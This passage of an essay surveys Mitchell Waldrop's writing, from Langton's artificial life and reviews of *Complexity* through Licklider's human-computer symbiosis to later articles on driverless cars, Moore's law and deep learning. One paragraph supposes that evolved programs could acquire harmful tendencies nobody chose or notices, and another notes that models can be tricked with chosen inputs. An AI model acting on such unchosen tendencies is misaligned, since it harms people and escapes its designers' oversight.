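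Langton thought the interesting rules lay in a narrow band between order and disorder, "the edge of chaos". In this band, a system is stable enough to store information and loose enough to pass it on. The passages Domsalla quotes from the book contain a much larger claim, that learning and evolution draw living systems to this band and then move them along it towards greater complexity.

Researchers challenged that claim soon after the book came out. Norman Packard, who coined the phrase "edge of chaos", had used simulated evolution to breed rules for deciding whether most cells in a row started out alive. He reported that the good rules gathered near the edge. Melanie Mitchell and James Crutchfield, also at Santa Fe, repeated the experiment in 1993 and got rules with values near one half instead. This makes sense because a good rule for that task should treat living and dead cells alike.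 Mitchell told Horgan that the idea was "a moving target" because its supporters kept changing their definition in response to such criticism.

Langton's view known as "strong a-life" matters more for the ethics of building machines than the edge of chaos does. If a programmer set up a world of simulated molecules, and these organised themselves into things that ate, reproduced and evolved, Langton would have considered those things alive. On that view, switching off the computer might kill something. One can doubt that this would be wrong without settling what life is, because being alive may not be enough to matter morally. Few people think it wrong to kill bacteria with antibiotics, though bacteria are alive.

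Evolved programs also pose a practical risk. In 1987 Waldrop hoped that engineers could write ethical concepts into a program's hierarchy of goals. Evolution instead favours whatever gets copied, so a population of programs could acquire tendencies that nobody chose and nobody notices until they cause harm. Some of Langton's colleagues expected people to create living organisms of their own design within a century, and wrote about the consequences for humanity.

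In its chapter on Langton's later work, *Complexity* calls top-down systems, in which everything is designed in advance, "touchy and fragile". This is a fair description of many expert systems. But a system that copes better because it adapts is also harder to check beforehand.

The chapter is titled "Waiting for Carnot". In Austin in 1984, Waldrop had told AI researchers how Sadi Carnot's study of steam engines led to thermodynamics. By 1992 he was writing about scientists who hoped for a similar theory of complexity but didn't yet have one.

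### Reviews of *Complexity*

Stein thought Waldrop had explained the ideas with "remarkable success", using little jargon and no equations. He disclosed in the review that he belonged to the institute's external faculty, which makes his praise somewhat less persuasive and his criticisms more so. He called the book "unabashedly partisan" and considered its neglect of research done elsewhere a major flaw, since a casual reader might conclude that the institute and the science were the same thing. He also thought parts of the book came close to hero-worship.

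Publishers Weekly's *Complexity* (1992), a short trade review, was cooler. The reviewer found the theory accessible but thought Waldrop had wasted this advantage on personalities and a long subplot about the institute's funding. The reviewer also expected more rigorous books to follow. *Let's have a bit of order*, a review in The Independent that also covered Lewin's book, called Waldrop "too chatty" but found both books well worth reading.

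The book is chatty partly because of its subject. A writer can summarise a finished theory without discussing its inventors, but in 1992 complexity was largely a set of hopes held by particular people. The drawback is that readers who come to like Arthur or Langton may become less critical of their ideas.

Horgan's article three years later described the institute as having a hype problem. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped found it, complained that some theorists there had too high a "mouth-to-brain ratio". The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith called artificial life "basically a fact-free science". Arthur blamed journalists for 90 per cent of the exaggeration. Horgan mentioned "several popular books" that had celebrated the institute. Waldrop's was an obvious candidate, though Horgan did not name it.

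Arthur's figure seems too high, because Holland himself had suggested in a public lecture that general principles of adaptive systems could point to ways of dealing with trade balances, AIDS and mental health. This is also awkward for Waldrop, who had told the AI researchers in Austin that reporters wouldn't need "Gee whiz" headlines if scientists gave them something substantive. The scientists at Santa Fe gave him a great deal of substance, and much of that substance was itself sensational.

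### *The Dream Machine* and human-computer symbiosis

Waldrop's next book was a history of computing centered on J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who in 1962 began running a new computing office at ARPA (now DARPA). Licklider had an unusually clear idea of what computers might be for, and a budget to fund people who could build them. Waldrop calls him "computing's Johnny Appleseed", after the American folk hero who planted apple trees across the frontier.

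Licklider set out the idea in a 1960 paper, "Man-Computer Symbiosis". He had tracked his working time and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, when comparing several experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent hours on calculations to put the results into comparable form, and then saw what they showed in a few seconds.

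He proposed that people would choose the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results. Computers would do the hours of calculation and other routine work in between, fast enough for a person to ask a question, look at the answer and change the question. In 1960 people typically handed a stack of punched cards to an operator and came back later for a printout, so this required new machines as well as new habits. He compared the partnership to that of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other, and Waldrop used the comparison for a chapter title.

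An autonomous mind would do the whole job, including deciding what to do next. In a symbiosis, the antibiotic program would estimate the chance of infection, show the doctor the evidence and recalculate if the doctor questioned an assumption, but the doctor would decide how bad a missed infection is. This returns most of the value judgement to a person, though whoever designs the display still makes part of it by deciding which side effects appear on the screen.

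Licklider's office paid for a good deal of AI research, including Marvin Minsky's work at MIT. He accepted that machines might eventually do most kinds of thinking better than people. Before then, he expected a period of symbiosis, which he said might last 10 years or 500, and he expected it to be the most creative time in human history. The paper is an argument about what to build in the meantime, and it gives no reason to think that autonomous minds are impossible or that building them would be a mistake.

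Waldrop told the story through people and places, following computers from the wartime ENIAC to the personal computer and networks from ARPA's Arpanet to the internet. In one episode, an engineer connects ARPA's director, Steve Lukasik, to the network in 1972 so that he can use e-mail, and Lukasik likes it so much that he puts the rest of the agency online. In another, the MIT computer scientist Robert Fano remembers that when people began sharing a machine, some smashed keyboards in frustration and others made friends by using each other's programs.

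Lisa Messeri (2006), in *Review of Waldrop's The Dream Machine*, written for a university course on the history of technology, placed the book closer to science writing than to science studies, which examines how research and technology shape society and are shaped by it. She found the story engaging and well told, but thought Waldrop did not connect it to the wider culture as the academic books on her course did. In class she had accused him of reciting history without saying anything about it, but she softened this in the review because she had come to see that he chose anecdotes that illustrate larger themes. Lukasik's story, for example, shows e-mail changing how managers work, though Waldrop does not state the point explicitly.

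Her original complaint is still partly valid. An anecdote can show that something happened, but not how typical it was or what would have happened otherwise. The claim that Licklider was the catalyst for personal computing depends on what would have happened without him. A biography is not well suited to answering that, because a writer who follows one man will naturally keep finding his influence.

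Alan Kay, a leading computer scientist at Xerox PARC, the laboratory that developed much of modern personal computing, called *The Dream Machine* the most accurate and detailed account of this history. Kay took part in the events, so he is a good judge of the facts but perhaps less neutral about their importance. His praise appears in the publisher's material for Stripe Press's 2018 edition, published 17 years after the original. That edition includes three texts by Licklider, among them the 1960 paper and a 1963 memo about an "Intergalactic Network" that anticipated the internet.

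### The National Science Foundation and *Nature*

From 2003 to July 2006 Waldrop was a public affairs officer at the National Science Foundation, the American agency that funds much of the country's basic research. He used his skills as a journalist there, but to explain the agency's research rather than to question it. He helped plan an overhaul of the agency's website and led teams of writers, illustrators and designers who produced material for it. He also served as acting editor of the media affairs group and advised officials on how to address the public.

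He freelanced again from 2007 and joined *Nature* in 2008. As editorial page editor until 2010, he planned and edited the unsigned articles that give the journal's opinion on scientific and political matters, so they are poor evidence of what Waldrop thought. As features editor until 2016, he chose the longer stories for the news section, commissioned writers and edited their work. An editor in that position influences coverage of a field through other people's articles, and that influence is hard to trace. He also wrote some features himself, including two on computing.

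### Later articles on computing and AI

"Autonomous vehicles: No drivers required", published in *Nature* in February 2015, was about self-driving cars. Its summary says that automation "could yield completely driverless cars in less than a decade". According to the excerpt in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Driverless cars in less than a decade*, the article began with electric shuttles that were to carry people around Greenwich, in London, that summer. The public trial of the shuttles did not start until 2017, with a staff member on board who could stop them.

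The longer forecast was more accurate. It came true for Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project and could choose its streets and map them in advance. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. But when the decade ended in early 2025, no car on sale could drive itself everywhere without supervision.

Waldrop also gave the usual argument for self-driving cars, that driver error causes about 90 per cent of accidents. That figure is the most that such cars could reduce accidents by eliminating driver error. If computers prevented 90 of every 100 accidents but caused 30 of their own, there would still be 40.

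A year later he wrote *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016). Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and for decades manufacturers treated it as a target. According to the article's summary, the industry would soon stop pursuing that target, and "things could get a lot more interesting".

Both statements have held up fairly well. The largest processor that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, announced in 2016 had about 15 billion transistors. In 2024 its leading product used chips with 104 billion each. That is a sevenfold increase in eight years, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a sixteenfold increase. Nvidia made up much of the difference by joining two chips in one package. Specialised processors also helped a great deal, because they do the arithmetic that neural networks need much faster than general-purpose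 chips can. Computing power for AI therefore kept growing despite the slowdown in Moore's law.

In January 2019 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published Waldrop's "What are the limits of deep learning?" Deep learning trains large networks of simple units on examples, and by then it had replaced expert systems as the main approach to AI. The article opens with a program that mistakes a banana for a toaster because of a small printed sticker beside it. Researchers also worried that networks needed enormous numbers of examples and that their decisions were hard to explain.

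The article was a reasonable account of the field in early 2019, but the field changed quickly. Language models learned from unlabeled text and could then pick up many new tasks from a few examples or a plain instruction. Deep-learning systems now write software and prove new theorems, so the gap between them and human thinkers is much smaller than it looked then. The other two worries still apply. People can trick models with carefully chosen inputs, and researchers can explain only part of what happens inside a large model.

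Waldrop still works as a freelance writer and editor. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, credits him with another book, *Cosmic Origins*, about how scientists came to understand how the universe began. The Pulitzer Center (2025) also lists a PNAS piece by him dated 12 February 2025, but the piece's subject is unclear.

No statement by Waldrop about AI from 2025 or 2026 has been found, though he may have made one somewhere less visible, since a freelancer's work appears in many publications. The closest available source for his recent views is his website, which he wrote after leaving *Nature*. In it, he asks how people should adjust to information technologies that make society freer and more open, "and yet more divided and dangerous". The list of "Big Questions" that follows includes the Big Bang, the origin of life and the use of evidence in policy, but not AI.
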